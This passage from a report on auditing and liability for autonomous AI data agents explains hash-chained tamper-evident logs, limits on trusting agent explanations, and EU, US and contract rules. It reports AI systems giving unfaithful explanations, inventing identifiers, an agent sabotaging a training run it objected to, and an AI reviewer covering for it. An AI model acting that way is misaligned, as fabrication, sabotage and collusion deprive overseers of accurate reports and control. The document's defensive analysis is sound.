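Agarwal and colleagues say that autonomous data systems need tamper-evident logs, meaning logs in which people can detect later changes, but they don't give a design. A common method links the entries with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th log entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the hash function. The chain starts from an agreed value h₀. Because each fingerprint depends on the one before it, changing an old entry changes every fingerprint that follows.

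In a simplified version, each entry eᵢ is a number, h₀ = 7, and H is the remainder after dividing 31hᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ by 997. Someone later changes the second entry from 450 to 451.

| Entry | Original value | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 337 | 337 |
| 2 | 450 | 927 | 928 |
| 3 | 88 | 909 | 940 |

An auditor who kept the last fingerprint, 909, would recalculate the chain, get 940 and know that something had changed. A forger could easily adjust another entry until this toy function gave 909 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. Nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

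The auditor's copy is essential because a person who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, so that the false chain still looks consistent. They can also delete the last few entries. To guard against this, the company has to regularly send the latest fingerprint somewhere that person can't alter, such as to an auditor or a separate cloud account. If it does so every hour and the agent takes 2,000 actions a day, about 83 recent actions at most could be changed or deleted without detection. AWS offers a version of this in CloudTrail, its service for logging activity in customers' accounts. CloudTrail can produce a signed file of fingerprints every hour and link each file to the previous one.

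A matching chain shows that nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the outside copy was made, but the entries may have been wrong from the start. If the gate recorded a production volume as "staging", the chain preserves the mistake. An action that bypassed the gate leaves no entry and no visible gap. The chain also can't show who was using a stolen token, or whether the person who clicked "approve" had read the request. If the fingerprints don't match, investigators know the log has changed but can't use the fingerprints to recover the original text, so the company also needs a second copy of the log.

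### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

An audit trail can include an agent's stated reason for an action, as long as the trail labels it as the agent's claim. An agent's later explanation can be plausible but wrong, as Wisp warned, because the language model can't look up a record of the calculation that produced its command. Asking "Why did you break the rule?" also encourages the agent to confess, whether or not the rule played any part.

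Experiments have found that models' explanations often leave out what influenced their answers. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped hints into questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning acknowledged this only about 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an investigator can't assume so in a particular case.

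Models can also invent supporting details. In an early run of AURA, one stage's reports contained 904 made-up session identifiers attached to real collection names, which made them look genuine. Kim and colleagues now use a program to remove any identifier that doesn't appear in the input. An investigator can similarly check the claims in an agent's explanation against the log.

A second model isn't always an independent check on the first. DeBardeleben cites a simulation by Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. The AI reviewer shared the objection and declined to report the sabotage.

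Notes an agent wrote before it acted are somewhat better evidence than its later explanations, because nobody had yet asked it to justify the damage. For example, the Wisp agent's "read-only" note shows that the agent had labelled the work harmless beforehand, though it doesn't prove what caused the command.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on logs and human oversight, but most autonomous data systems will probably fall outside them because they cover only "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, such as cloud services, data centres and DNS providers.

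"Safety component" has a narrow meaning here. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health, safety and property. Its examples include fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres, and it excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that tunes a cloud provider's databases is therefore unlikely to be high-risk, even if thousands of businesses depend on those databases, but one that handles emergency cooling in a data centre might be.

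A data system can also qualify under another listed use, for instance if it is part of a system that assesses people's creditworthiness. Borderline cases remain uncertain. Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission issued draft guidelines on classification in 2026.

Three articles of the Act matter most for supervision and records:

- **Article 12** requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, as the European Commission's *Article 12* sets out. The purposes, listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, are to identify risks and substantial modifications and to support monitoring by the system's provider and its users. The article doesn't require chained hashes.
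- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state.
- **Article 26** applies to the organisation that uses the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a serious enough risk. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

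In December 2026, none of these duties is in force for high-risk systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. The duties will apply to stand-alone systems, including those for critical digital infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

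### When personal data disappear

The GDPR already applies, whether or not an AI system is high-risk. Its definition of a personal data breach includes accidental destruction or loss, so a deletion can be a breach even if nobody stole anything.

Suppose one of PocketOS's customers had rented out cars in France. The rental company would be the "controller", because it decides why and how to use its drivers' details. PocketOS would be a "processor" working on its behalf, and Railway would be a processor working for PocketOS. Under Article 33, PocketOS would have to tell the rental company about the breach without undue delay. The rental company would then have to notify the data protection authority, within 72 hours of learning about the breach if feasible, unless the breach was unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending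 the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only when the risk is high.

If the risk to the drivers was high, Article 34 would generally require the rental company to tell them too. A missing car booking might not pose a high risk, but a missing allergy record could. Even when no notification is required, the controller must document the breach, its effects and the remedy, which is much easier with a good audit trail.

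Article 32 requires companies to have security appropriate to the risk in place before an incident. Where appropriate, this includes regularly testing the safeguards and being able to restore personal data promptly after an incident. An untested backup could therefore be a legal problem. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

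People harmed by a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation under Article 82. A controller or processor escapes liability if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the harm. A company would not prove this by blaming its agent, because the company chose the agent and gave it access.

### The new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so an individual can claim compensation from the maker of defective software without proving negligence. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Courts can also order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include logs.

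The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, but not if the data is used for professional purposes. Recital 22 extends this exclusion to data used both professionally and privately. PocketOS and its customers could not have claimed for their booking records even if the directive had applied to them. A lecturer who lost course notes could not claim either. If a defective agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person could claim, but perhaps not if a free backup was available, since they might have suffered no material loss.

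Businesses therefore have to rely on their contracts and national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on who pays when an AI agent causes damage. Courts mainly apply state law on contracts, negligence and defective products. Under the economic loss rule, which varies between states, a business usually can't sue for negligence over purely financial losses and has to rely on its contract. Courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts as damaged property. For a company in PocketOS's position, the contracts with its suppliers would probably matter most.

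Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The law is close to the answer to Matthias given above, because a court can examine what people could foresee without treating the agent's autonomy as an excuse.

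Unlike the GDPR, state data breach laws mostly cover unauthorised access to, or acquisition of, personal data, so an accidental deletion often creates no duty to notify anyone.

### What contracts leave to the customer

Standard terms for software and cloud services usually put most of the risk of data loss on the customer. Under these terms, the provider typically supplies the service "as is", makes the customer responsible for backups, excludes compensation for lost data and profits, and caps any remaining liability. AWS's standard customer agreement, for example, has long excluded liability for lost data and limited claims to what the customer paid for the relevant service over the previous 12 months.

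If a contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees, a business that pays $50 a month for a database and loses $40,000 when an agent deletes it could recover at most $600, or 1.5% of the loss. Terms for AI products often also require the customer to review the output, which makes it harder to blame the supplier for a command that someone approved. The business may have similar terms with its own customers, who then bear the loss themselves.

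Many legal systems don't let a company use these clauses to exclude liability for deliberate wrongdoing, and some also restrict exclusions for gross negligence or in unfair standard terms. Under the Product Liability Directive, a maker can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured individual.

Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher liability cap for data loss. They can also require each supplier to keep its logs for a set period and share them after an incident. Without that term, a company may have to rely on the supplier it blames to provide the evidence it needs.
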